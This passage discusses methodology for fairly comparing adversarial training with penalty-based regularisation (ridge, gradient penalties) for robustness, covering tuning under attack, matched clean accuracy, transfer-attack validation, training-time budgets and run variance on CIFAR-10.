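The difference between adversarial training and ridge is 0.89 when ridge is tuned in the ordinary way and 0.52 when it is tuned under attack. Switching to the matching penalty removes the difference. Comparing adversarial training only with ridge tuned in the ordinary way could therefore wrongly suggest that penalties do not work. The two best models are identical here because the features are uncorrelated. They may differ on real data, and computing the same table on test examples would show by how much.

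Matching clean accuracy usually takes more work for networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues nearly matched it, with 77.8% for the penalty and 77.2% for adversarial training, so their 4.5-point difference under attack is easy to interpret. Ross and Doshi-Velez used a simpler rule that suits a developer who has to ship one model. Among the values of λ that kept at least 97% of normal validation accuracy, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on attacked validation images. But their validation attacks came from other networks, so the choice is little evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker who has the defended network itself.

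When the trade-off curves cross, the better method depends on how much clean accuracy the developer can give up. If training time is the main constraint, the comparison should also give each method the same number of hours. A gradient penalty may then beat adversarial training that had to stop early, even if it would lose with unlimited time. Small differences should be checked with repeated runs. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of about one point across five folds of the data, so a one-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.
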